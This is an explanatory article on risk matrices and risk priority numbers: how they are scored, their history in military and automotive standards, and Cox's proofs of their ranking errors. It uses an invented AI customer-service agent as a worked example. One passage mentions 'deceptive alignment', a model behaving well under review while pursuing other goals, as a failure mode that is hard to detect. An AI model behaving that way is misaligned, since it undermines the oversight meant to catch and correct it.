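# Risk matrices, risk priority numbers and their known flaws

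## How risk matrices and risk priority numbers work

A risk matrix is a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood, with categories such as "rare" or "likely", and by severity, with categories such as "minor" or "catastrophic". Each cell gives a risk level, usually as a colour, and companies often call the grid a heat map. A risk priority number, or RPN, rates a way that a product or process can fail. A team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and manufacturers have long used one tool or the other, and both are now used in artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists risk matrices among the methods for analysing AI risks and notes that some AI developers include basic ones in their published safety frameworks.

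Risk matrices and risk priority numbers both help people decide where to spend limited safety effort. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an AI system that processes audit documents, and 220 test runs produced more than 10,000 findings. An analyst who treats all findings alike spends as long on a trivial one as on a critical one. The team therefore graded findings by severity, sent 243 of them to people and left 10,210 to automated tracking.

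### Hazards, failure modes and the log

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, distinguishes a hazard from a mishap, an unplanned event in which someone dies or something breaks. People often confuse the two. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, gives the example of a contaminated runway, where the contaminated surface is the hazard and an aircraft running off the end is a possible consequence.

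A failure mode is a way something can fail. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing failure modes, part by part or step by step, with the causes and effects of each and the controls already in place. The American Society for Quality's *FMEA* describes the usual order of work. A team drawn from design, manufacturing, maintenance, sales and other departments fixes the scope, names each function with a verb and a noun, and asks how that function could go wrong. The team writes down the consequences before it scores anything.

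This section uses one invented example to explain both tools. A company runs an AI customer-service agent. The agent is a language model that answers questions in a chat window and can look up and send account records. It may give dangerous medical advice or send a customer's record to the wrong person. In the first case, the hazard is that the agent answers health questions on which it is unreliable, the failure mode is a wrong dose stated with confidence, and the consequence is a poisoned customer.

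The company would enter both problems in a hazard log, a running record of a system's hazards and their ratings, controls and status. MIL-STD-882E requires this record to include, among other things, the initial risk, the target risk, the chosen controls, proof that the controls work, and the name of the decision to accept the remaining risk. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* already tells health organizations that adopt AI note-takers to keep a hazard log, and suggests missing, incorrect or delayed information as typical clinical hazards. Developers of the most capable models are partway there, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), since they publish test results and documents outlining a model's risks and how they mitigated them.

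### Building a five-by-five matrix

NPSA's *Model matrix* (2026), named after the National Patient Safety Agency, is a widely copied UK health service template. Its first instruction is to define the risk by the harm that might follow. "The chatbot gives bad advice" is too vague, because bad advice may cause no harm or may kill someone.

The user then scores severity, which the template calls consequence, by picking the row that fits the kind of harm and reading across from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A death scores 5, so the medical advice gets a 5. A single breach of a statutory duty scores 3, which fits the misdirected record. An injury that keeps someone off work for 4 to 14 days also scores 3, as does a legal claim of between £10,000 and £100,000. Whoever drew up the table decided that these harms should score the same, and everyone who uses it adopts that decision.

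Likelihood is scored next, also from 1 to 5, and refers to the harm rather than the failure. For example, the agent might give bad advice every week while customers almost never act on it. NPSA prefers a predicted frequency, falls back on a probability over a set period such as the life of a project, and allows verbal descriptions when neither number is available. Harm from medical advice scores 2, "unlikely", because nobody expects it but it could happen. The misdirected record scores 4, "likely", because it will probably happen, though not persistently.

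The user then multiplies the two scores and reads off the band.

| Severity | 1 Rare | 2 Unlikely | 3 Possible | 4 Likely | 5 Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Catastrophic | 5 moderate | 10 high (medical advice) | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| 4 Major | 4 moderate | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| 3 Moderate | 3 low | 6 moderate | 9 high | 12 high (wrong recipient) | 15 extreme |
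| 2 Minor | 2 low | 4 moderate | 6 moderate | 8 high | 10 high |
| 1 Negligible | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 moderate | 5 moderate |

Both hazards land in the "high" band, with the misdirected record slightly ahead, 12 to 10.

Each colour in the matrix needs an assigned action. The health template lets each organization choose the actions, while ICAO specifies them for aviation. In the red zone, the operator must reduce the risk at once or stop the activity. In the yellow zone, it may continue subject to controls and perhaps a manager's signature. In the green zone, it need do nothing more. After reducing a risk, the operator rates it again. In ICAO's example, an airline wants to fly aircraft that were stored during the pandemic without proper maintenance, and the first rating is red. The airline rehires staff, completes the overdue work, adds test flights and rates the risk again, hoping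 for yellow or green. ICAO says that no data support the rating in this example, which serves only to show the method.

Many matrices are lookup tables, in which the designer assigns a level to each cell instead of multiplying scores, and the choice of table can change how hazards rank. On ICAO's grid, the two customer-service hazards, placed in the corresponding rows and columns, both come out yellow. TEWV, an English mental health trust, uses a different grid for health software in its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), with levels from 1 to 5. On that grid, the medical advice hazard ranks higher because an unlikely catastrophe gets a 4, which makes elimination or control mandatory. The likely, middling harm gets a 3, which the trust may accept if further reduction is impractical.

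### Building a risk priority number

A risk priority number (RPN) combines three scores for a failure mode, one more than a risk matrix uses. Each score runs from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how serious the failure's effect is. If a failure has several effects, ASQ tells the team to record only the worst. Occurrence (O) rates how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection (D) rates how hard it is to catch. The RPN is S × O × D, so it runs from 1 to 1,000.

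For the customer-service agent, the relevant lines of the worksheet might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Current control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous medical advice | Customer is seriously harmed | Staff review a sample of chats | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Sends a record to the wrong person | Private data reach a stranger | Software compares account details | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |

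The detection score confuses newcomers because a high number means poor detection. On the scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a 1 means that current controls are almost certain to catch the failure. The statistician Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that a 10 means detection is impossible. The scale runs this way so that a larger number is worse for all three scores, and a larger product always means a more urgent problem. If good detection received a high score, better controls would raise a failure's priority.

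If the company adds a filter that catches most dangerous answers before the customer sees them, D might fall from 5 to 2 and the RPN from 90 to 36, with severity and occurrence unchanged. Verbal detection ratings can mislead because a low chance of detection gets a high D score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through the failure mode of "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under review while pursuing other goals, and rates its detection "extremely low". This describes the chance of catching the failure, so it becomes a 9 or a 10 on a ten-point worksheet.

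Definitions also differ over when detection has to happen. Wheeler describes how hard a failure is to detect in advance, while the health-care version in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* is based on how likely people are to notice a failure once it has occurred. The difference is large for a misdirected record, because a check before sending prevents the breach, while a complaint from the wrong recipient only reveals it.

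The team starts with the largest RPN and works down the list, so the misdirected record comes first. Many teams also set an action threshold, a score at which they must treat the problem. In ASQ's example, a manufacturer that packages tablets treats any RPN above 125 as high and acts until every failure scores below that threshold. Under that rule, the AI company would not have to act on either problem.

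### What kind of numbers these are

Whether 120 is worse than 90 depends on what the scores measure. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. The two types that matter here are ordinal and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's classic example was mineral hardness, where the numbers show that one mineral is harder than another but not by how much. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero and equal units, and the only permissible change is to multiply every number by a constant, as when converting inches to feet. Deaths, dollars and probabilities are on ratio scales, so multiplying them makes sense.

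Severity and likelihood categories are ordinal. Numbering them 1 to 5 and calculating with those numbers makes the method semi-quantitative, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several numberings for five-level scales, including 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. This numbering preserves the order, so it is just as legitimate by Stevens's test. If it is used for severity alone, the medical advice scores 2 × 16 = 32 and the misdirected record scores 4 × 4 = 16, which reverses their ranking. If it is used for likelihood as well, both score 32.

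Averaging scores raises the same difficulty. Mississippi State University suggests that when one team member scores a failure 2 and another scores it 6, the team may settle on 4. That treats the steps on the scale as equal. Stevens held that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it had led to fruitful results in many cases.

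Analysts usually check a ranking against quantitative risk, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a misdirected record has an 80% chance of occurring within a year and would cost £50,000, giving a quantitative risk of £40,000 a year. Suppose also that harm from medical advice would cost £5 million. Its quantitative risk is £100,000 a year if its annual probability is 2%, but £10,000 if the probability is 0.2%. The harm should therefore rank above the misdirected record in the first case and below it in the second, but the matrix scores it 10 in both because "unlikely" could describe either probability.

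Scoring risks this way can lead to range compression, rank reversal and false precision. Range compression means giving the same rating to risks that differ greatly in size. MIL-STD-882E, for instance, puts losses of $1 million and $9 million in the same severity category. Rank reversal means rating a smaller quantitative risk above a larger one. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 and the plane 4 on his four-point scales, although the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper gives about 100 litres for the car, which is still less than the plane loses.) False precision means giving a numerical score that suggests more knowledge than its inputs contain. If the AI company's team had given the medical advice a 3 for occurrence instead of a 2, the RPN would have been 135, enough to top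 the list and cross ASQ's threshold.

### Which evidence answers which question

The most direct test of either tool would be to compare accident rates in organizations that use it with those in similar organizations that rank dangers some other way. Most of the available evidence answers narrower questions. Standards specify what people are supposed to do with a rating, but they don't show whether doing it makes anyone safer. A mathematical proof can show which errors a matrix must produce under stated assumptions, whoever fills it in, but data are needed to find out how often real hazards meet those assumptions. An analyst can also count every possible combination of RPN scores, or recalculate an old worksheet with a different formula. This shows how much of a ranking comes from the arithmetic, but not which ranking is correct.

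Other evidence concerns the people who do the scoring. Experiments can test whether readers understand "unlikely" in the same way and whether coloured cells change their choices, at least in the experiment. Comparisons of scorers measure whether two teams give the same hazard the same rating, though teams that agree could both be wrong. A case report can prove that somebody adjusted a score to stay under a threshold, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Surveys of experts record what practitioners believe and which methods they prefer. The frameworks that AI companies publish show what those companies have committed to, but checking whether they keep those commitments requires internal company records.

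## How standards spread the two tools

Both tools spread largely through contracts. A company that wanted to sell aircraft to the US military or brakes to a carmaker had to follow the customer's standard, whether or not anyone had shown that the prescribed method prevented accidents. Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that the tools work. Comparing editions of the standards shows which safeguards dropped out as the tools moved from weapons programmes to boardrooms.

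### The matrix in MIL-STD-882

The US Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882, titled *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for*, in July 1969. According to a briefing held by the US National Defense Industrial Association, the standard made safety programmes mandatory for everything the Department bought. Revision A added probability in June 1977, when severity categories were already long established.

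Revision A, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), has four severity categories, from "catastrophic" to "negligible", and six probability levels, from "frequent" to "impossible". Its section on risk assessment gives the example of a ranking by "a mathematical combination" of numbers assigned to the two scales, but supplies neither the numbers nor the formula. The section does not combine the scales in a grid. The Department thought that severity alone would generally be enough early in design, when the priority was to eliminate hazards.

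By January 1993, revision C, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), contained two example matrices and a hazard risk index, which gives each cell a code or number. The matrix therefore entered the series with either revision B, issued in March 1984, or revision C. *Systems safety including DOD standards* quotes revision B's stated purpose, which included reducing risk "to a level acceptable to the managing activity", usually the government office buying the system. That aim requires some way of expressing levels of risk.

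The first matrix in revision C labels its cells from 1A to 4E and gives example probabilities for each row. The second numbers its cells from 1 (worst) to 20. The table below combines the probabilities from the first with the numbers from the second.

| Frequency | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 10) | 1 | 3 | 7* | 13 |
| Probable (1 in 10 to 1 in 100) | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
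| Occasional (1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000) | 4 | 6 | 11* | 18 |
| Remote (1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million) | 8 | 10* | 14 | 19 |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

The asterisks mark three cells that the two matrices treat differently. A frequent, marginal hazard is "unacceptable" in the first matrix but "undesirable" in the second, which leaves the decision to the buyer. The other two are undesirable in the first and acceptable after review in the second. The Department admitted that it had assigned the 20 numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", and presented both matrices as examples that would not fit every programme. But if a contract cited revision C without further detail, the contractor had to use the first matrix to determine the acceptable level of risk.

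The Department gave every cell its own number because multiplying the two scores hides information that matters for setting priorities. For example, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 all come to 12. The NHS template multiplies the two scores despite this problem.

The example probabilities are crude. The "remote" row covers a thousandfold range, so it puts very different risks in the same category. But engineers who disagreed about what a word meant could check it against the probabilities, and the meanings did change between revisions. In revision A, a "remote" hazard was so unlikely that one could assume it would never affect a given item. Revision C used nearly the same description for "improbable" and moved "remote" up to mean unlikely but possible.

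Revision C also tied probability to the planned life of the system. It described each level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet, whose size the user was supposed to define. The difference can be large. If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during one aircraft's life, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 500 is about 39%.

The rules about who could accept a risk also changed. Under revision A, the contractor brought any serious hazard it could not control to the managing activity. Revision C added an example grid that assigned each level of risk to a named office. The programme manager could accept low risks, the Program Executive Officer medium risks, and the Service Acquisition Executive high risks. Revision D, *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, issued in 2000 during a drive to simplify military purchasing, left the question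 to a separate regulation. The Department of Defense defines the authorities for revision E, issued in 2012, in another document, Instruction 5000.02, so anyone who copies only the grid from revision E gets the risk levels without the rules on who must accept them.

Revision E made the ratings harder to misuse in arithmetic by replacing both the hazard risk index and the values from 1 to 20 with a risk assessment code such as 3D, as a second NDIA briefing explains. It also defined severity and probability, which revision D had not. For software, it kept revision C's practice of rating how much control the software has instead of guessing how often it will fail.

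Revision E is still in use. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (October 2024) reported for the Department that the standard was first amended in September 2023 and that a working group had found 62 gaps in it. The group could recommend writing a revision F, cancelling the standard or adopting a civilian one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E, and there is no sign that revision F has appeared since.

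### From military FMEA to the automotive RPN

Most histories trace FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure from 1949. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* follows this account and treats MIL-STD-1629A as a later revision. But the cover of that standard, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), lists other predecessors: a shipboard standard from 1974 and an aviation standard from 1977. The 1949 text is hard to find. When a member of a quality engineers' forum asked in *History of FMEA* who had seen it, nobody produced a copy. This is weak evidence against the 1949 date, but it suggests that many people who cite the document have never read it.

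MIL-STD-1629A added a second step to FMEA, criticality analysis, which ranks failure modes by severity and probability together. Where failure data existed, the analyst calculated a criticality number for each mode by multiplying four quantities: the part's failure rate, the share of its failures that occur in this mode, the probability that such a failure causes the stated loss, and the operating time. If a valve fails 10 times per million hours, 30% of its failures leave it stuck shut, and half of those end the mission, the criticality number for sticking shut on a 20-hour mission is 0.00001 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 3 in 100,000. This number is on a ratio scale, so a mode with twice the number should cause twice as many losses. Where data were missing, the analyst used lettered probability levels and a criticality matrix.

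The RPN replaces the measured failure rate in MIL-STD-1629A's criticality calculation with an occurrence score, leaves out the operating time and adds detection as a third factor. A MIL-STD-1629A worksheet could record how an operator would discover a failure, but the standard's definition of criticality did not include detection. Some automotive occurrence tables give failure rates beside the scores, but the RPN calculation uses only the scores.

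Writers often credit Ford with bringing FMEA to the car industry in the 1970s, and some say the company invented it in 1977. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, rejects both claims because Ford and Toyota were using the method before 1977. SAE, the engineering society that publishes the automotive standard J1739, says FMEA reached the industry in the late 1960s. Hollenback (1977), in the SAE paper *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, also gives reason to doubt that Ford invented it. The paper described the methodology as "not new", ranked failures with criticality numbers and cited procedures from the Apollo programme and the Navy. Ford may well have popularized FMEA among its suppliers, but none of this evidence shows who first multiplied severity, occurrence and detection.

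SAE dates the industry's emphasis on standard scoring criteria and forms to the early 1990s. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, published the first edition of its FMEA manual in February 1993, followed by further editions in 1995, 2001 and 2008. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors held the copyright, and the manual was meant for their suppliers. The fourth edition, AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), describes itself as guidance without requirements. A supplier working under J1739, however, needed a documented reason and the customer's agreement to deviate from it.

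That fourth edition also advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk, and against setting RPN thresholds like the one in ASQ's tablet packager example. An appendix offered alternatives, including severity times occurrence. The industry was therefore discouraging reliance on the RPN eleven years before a joint American and German handbook replaced it with action priority tables in 2019.

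In the foreword to MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense wrote that probably the greatest criticism of FMEA was "its limited use in improving designs". It blamed analysts who worked too late or in isolation from the designers. The Department cancelled the standard in August 1998 without a replacement. Richard Harpster, an FMEA specialist commenting on Barsalou's article, says the standard was cancelled because it was ineffective, but the line he quotes from the cancellation notice only directs users to other documents.

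### From programme risk to the corporate heat map

During the 1990s, people began using the matrix for late deliveries and cost overruns as well as accidents. The Pentagon was relying less on military specifications and supervising contractors less closely. According to a Department of Defense guide to risk in acquisition, programme managers had gained more control and, with it, new risks. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Center had a tool called Risk Matrix for this kind of problem. INCOSE's *Performing A Baseline Assessment to Manage Risks Using Risk Matrix* describes how MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, turned the tool into a simple group exercise.

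Paul Garvey and Zachary Lansdowne of MITRE described the method in *Risk Matrix* (1998). A team rates each risk's impact from negligible to critical, where "critical" means that the programme would fail, and places its probability in one of five percentage bands. Because many risks fall in the same cell, the method breaks ties with a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each risk by how many others beat it on each scale. The percentage bands defined likelihood numerically, and the programme's end date gave users a natural exposure period. However, the Borda count meant that the order of two risks could depend on which other risks were on the list.

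Later grids were often looser, even in the military. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army example from 2009 that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall found no explanation for the scores or weights, and no guidance on where one category ends and the next begins. Wall describes the formula as a weighted product, but the printed scores are weighted sums, with 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 in the top cell. In a product, the weights would be pointless, because they would multiply every cell by 0.24 and leave the ranking unchanged.

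The most influential model for general management was probably AS/NZS 4360, a risk management standard that Australia and New Zealand first published in 1995. The 1999 edition included an example grid with five likelihood levels, from "rare" to "almost certain", and five consequence levels. "Rare" meant that an event might occur only in exceptional circumstances, with no stated probability or time period. An "extreme" risk required immediate action and a "high" one required senior management's attention, but the grid did not specify which manager could accept either. Organizations were meant to adapt these tables, and the standard also allowed quantitative analysis. An organization that copied the grid unchanged had much less guidance than a contractor using MIL-STD-882C.

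The NHS template uses the same five likelihood words but prefers to back them with numbers.

In the United States, accountants and auditors brought the format into company reporting. COSO, a committee sponsored by five of their professional bodies, published a framework for enterprise risk management in 2004 that had companies assess the likelihood and impact of events across the whole business. A coloured grid suited this task because a board could see fraud, fire and the loss of a major customer on one page. Some of COSO's guidance included numbers. *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a paper it commissioned in 2012, offers a sample likelihood scale with both frequencies and percentage chances over the life of an asset or project, so companies that drew a heat map without such a scale did so by choice.

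ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, replaced AS/NZS 4360 in 2009 and was revised in 2018. It does not require a matrix, but it expects organizations to identify a "risk owner" with the accountability and authority to manage each risk. This partly makes up for the missing names, though the standard has no equivalent of the military rule that larger risks must go to more senior people.

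Its companion, IEC/ISO 31010, is a catalogue of assessment techniques that includes the matrix. The current edition, from 2019, lists the matrix's weaknesses. A valid matrix takes expertise to design, the categories are hard to define without ambiguity, and different people may rate the same risk differently. When a risk could have mild or disastrous consequences, users must choose one, and the rating depends on their choice. They also cannot add ratings together, so they cannot count several low risks as a medium one. The rating also depends on how finely users divide the risks. A company that logs "data breach" as one risk might rate it likely, but if it logged twelve kinds of breach separately, it might rate each one unlikely and have no red ratings.

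The 2006 edition of IEC 60812, the international FMEA standard, also warned of gaps between the possible RPN values, different combinations of scores that give the same RPN, and large jumps in the RPN when one score changes by a single point. The 2018 edition, now current, added alternative ways to calculate the RPN and a method based on a criticality matrix.

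## What mathematical proof shows about risk matrices

Most of the weaknesses that IEC/ISO 31010 lists arise because people define categories loosely or rate the same risk differently. But a matrix would produce errors even if its users had perfect information and agreed on every rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out to show which errors no designer can avoid. He noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improved decisions.

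### The equal-risk line

Cox checked a matrix's ratings against quantitative risk, which is probability times loss. On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows the size of the loss from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst loss under consideration. The vertical axis shows probability, also from 0 to 1. Every risk is a point in the square, and the matrix divides the square into cells.

A loss of 1 with a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 0.5 with a probability of 0.5 both have a quantitative risk of 0.25. The line through all points with the same risk is an equal-risk line. It slopes downwards from left to right, because a larger loss needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so an equal-risk line has to cut through cells, and risks of different sizes end up in the same cell.

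Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk Matrices*, drew nine equal-risk lines across a five-by-five grid and gave an example of the resulting rank reversal. One hazard has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, so its quantitative risk is 0.05. Another has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 0.65, so its risk is about 0.03. Their grid rates the first "medium" and the second "high" because the second falls one column further to the right. Moving the grid lines or adding more of them changes which hazards are misranked but does not remove the error.

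### Why red cannot touch green

Since some errors are unavoidable, Cox proposed a minimum requirement called weak consistency, which is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. This requirement doesn't restrict the colours in between, so, as Krisper points out, risks in the middle classes may be as small as some in the lowest class or as large as some in the highest.

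Even this modest condition rules out many grids. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the paper and gives the proofs of two lemmas.

The first lemma is that no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers losses from 0.2 to 0.4, the red cell to its right covers losses from 0.4 to 0.6, and both cover probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. At the midpoint of their shared edge, the loss is 0.4 and the probability is 0.7, so the risk is 0.28. The equal-risk line through that midpoint rises into the green cell and falls into the red one. Above the line, the green cell contains a point with a loss of 0.39 and a probability of 0.79, which gives a risk of 0.31. Below the line, the red cell contains a point with a loss of 0.41 and a probability of 0.61, which gives a risk of 0.25. The green risk is larger,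 which violates weak consistency. The same argument works for any shared edge, horizontal or vertical, however small the cells are.

The second lemma is that no red cell can lie in the bottom row or the left column if the bottom-left cell is green. Every cell in the bottom row includes probabilities close to zero, and every cell in the left column includes losses close to zero, so all of them contain tiny risks. On a five-by-five grid, the green bottom-left cell contains a loss of 0.1 with a probability of 0.1, a risk of 0.01. The bottom-right cell contains a loss of 0.9 with a probability of 0.01, a risk of 0.009. Colouring the bottom-right cell red would rate this smaller risk as more serious than the larger one.

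It follows that a weakly consistent matrix with red and green cells needs at least one more colour to separate them.

The NHS template passes the test if its five levels are equal fifths of each axis, though it does not define them that way. The largest risk in a "low" cell is then 0.12 and the smallest in an "extreme" cell is 0.32. But a "moderate" risk can be as large as 0.24 and a "high" one as small as 0.12, so a manager who always deals with "high" before "moderate" will sometimes treat a risk half as large as one left for later.

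### Which colourings remain

Cox added two more conditions. The first, betweenness, is that the rating should not go straight from green to red as probability and loss both increase steadily. A two-by-two grid always fails this condition. Its only possible red cell is the top-right one, which meets the green bottom-left cell at the centre of the grid, so a rising line through that point goes directly from green to red.

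The other condition is consistent colouring. Ideally, equal risks would always get the same colour, but the equal-risk lines make that impossible, so Cox applied the idea only to red and green. A cell should be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between red and green cells, or contains risks larger than some red ones and risks smaller than some green ones.

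Cox proved that in any matrix meeting all three conditions, the left column and bottom row are entirely green, and the second column from the left and second row from the bottom contain no red. A three-by-three grid with three colours can therefore have only one pattern. The table shows this pattern and the range of quantitative risk in each cell.

| Probability | Loss 0 to 1/3 | Loss 1/3 to 2/3 | Loss 2/3 to 1 |
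|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | green (0 to 3/9) | yellow (2/9 to 6/9) | red (4/9 to 1) |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | green (0 to 2/9) | yellow (1/9 to 4/9) | yellow (2/9 to 6/9) |
| 0 to 1/3 | green (0 to 1/9) | green (0 to 2/9) | green (0 to 3/9) |

The four-by-four pattern is similar. The left column and bottom row are green, the four cells in the top-right corner are red, and the other five are yellow.

The claim that only one pattern works may be too strong. Eight to Late gives a plausibility argument for the theorem instead of the full proof, and the conditions as worded there seem to allow other patterns. One candidate for the three-by-three table keeps only the bottom-left cell green, turns the two yellow cells that border the red one red, and makes everything else yellow. Every red risk is then at least 2/9 and every green risk at most 1/9, so weak consistency holds. A rising line from green to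 red still crosses yellow. Each yellow cell either lies between the extremes or overlaps both. Some cells tie at a corner, but so does the centre cell in Cox's own pattern. Unless the full proof relies on a stricter definition, designers have more freedom than the theorem suggests. The two lemmas hold either way, because they need only weak consistency.

For five-by-five grids, Cox himself gave two patterns. The following one meets all three conditions.

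| Probability | Loss 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | green | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | green | green | yellow | yellow | red |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | green | green | green | green | green |
| 0 to 0.2 | green | green | green | green | green |

Another pattern that meets the conditions has red only in the top-right corner, yellow in the three cells around it and green in the other 21. Few safety managers would accept either pattern, because both rate a 35% chance of the worst possible loss as green. The conditions guarantee that the colours are in a sensible order, but they don't guarantee that a green risk is safe enough to ignore.

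### How often the order is wrong

Weak consistency guarantees the right order only when one hazard is red and the other green. According to Pickering and Cowley, Cox (2009), in *Limitations of Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices*, assumed that hazards are spread evenly over the square and put the chance of this at 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%, for a five-by-five grid. The fractions match the pattern above, which has 3 red cells and 17 green ones. But this product covers only the case where the first hazard is red and the second green. The reverse is just as likely, so the correct figure is about 16%. The 2008 paper's example of "less than 10%" may come from the same calculation.

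People who can see the cells as well as the colours can rank risks considerably better. One cell certainly outranks another if its smallest risk is at least as large as the other's largest. On the five-by-five grid, one cell outranks the other in 336 of the 625 ordered pairs of cells, or 54%. Much of the loss of information therefore comes from reducing 25 cells to three colours.

A matrix can also rank hazards correctly even when it can't guarantee a correct ranking. The simplest example is a two-by-two matrix cut at 0.5 on each axis, with one low cell, two medium cells and one high cell. If hazards are spread evenly and independently across the two axes, the exact results for a random pair are as follows.

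| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Matrix puts the larger risk higher | 57.7% |
| Matrix gives both the same rating | 37.5% |
| Matrix puts the smaller risk higher | 4.8% |

On these assumptions, ties are a much bigger problem than reversals. Using the matrix and tossing a coin to break ties would order about 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time. Most reversals involve a low and a medium hazard, and the matrix puts about one in six of those pairs in the wrong order.

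### When a matrix is worse than a coin toss

The result changes completely if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Cox's example uses the same two-by-two grid but puts every hazard on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus loss.

A hazard on this line is in the low cell if its loss is between 0.25 and 0.5, since its probability is then also between 0.25 and 0.5. The quantitative risk is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at either end of that range and higher in between, peaking at 0.141 where both numbers are 0.375. All other hazards on the line are rated medium, and their risks are below 0.125. For example, a loss of 0.1 with a probability of 0.65 gives a risk of 0.065. So whenever two of these hazards have different ratings, the one with the higher rating has the smaller risk.

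If the losses are spread evenly along the line, the matrix gives two randomly chosen hazards different ratings in four-ninths of cases, and in all of those cases it ranks the pair in the wrong order. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the matrix orders only 28% of pairs correctly, which is why Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless".

A negative correlation alone is not enough to cause this, however. If the line is moved up so that probability equals 1.25 minus the loss, the correlation is just as negative, but the hazards now fall in the medium and high cells, and every high risk exceeds 0.375 while every medium risk is below it. The matrix never reverses a pair, and if ties are broken by a coin toss, it orders 72% of pairs correctly. The result depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cell borders, which users cannot check without numbers.

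Negative correlations between frequency and severity are probably common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that safety work produces them, because people try hardest to prevent the worst events. They tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. The infections ranged from HIV, which was severe and very rare among donors, to Epstein-Barr virus, which was mild and nearly universal. The rank correlation was −0.81.

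The matrix did not reverse the order of any two of the 12 infections. It rated Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, above TT virus, with a risk of 3. Range compression was severe, since the green category held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after inventing hazards to fill a gap in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated yellow, while TT virus was rated green despite its higher risk of 3. They concluded that the problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case.

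This is only slightly reassuring, because twelve infections are a small sample and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, then used them both to place each infection in the matrix and to calculate its risk. Their frequency and severity scales also increased tenfold at each step, whereas Cox's example used equal intervals. Checking a matrix against real outcomes is even harder. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, lists the lack of objective evaluation methods among the problems with matrix-based warnings, even though weather services issue warnings often and can see what happens afterwards.

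### Many small leaks and one large one

Another of Cox's examples doesn't depend on how hazards are distributed. One aircraft fuel system leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

Krisper rates both leaks with MIL-STD-882C. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, "frequent", which has no upper limit, so their order depends entirely on severity. The user judges severity per occurrence, so an ounce is negligible, while ten pounds is marginal or even critical. On the standard's scale from 1 (worst) to 20, the ounce leak gets 13 and the ten-pound leak gets 7 or 3. The ten-pound leak is therefore rated more urgent, even though it loses far less fuel in total.

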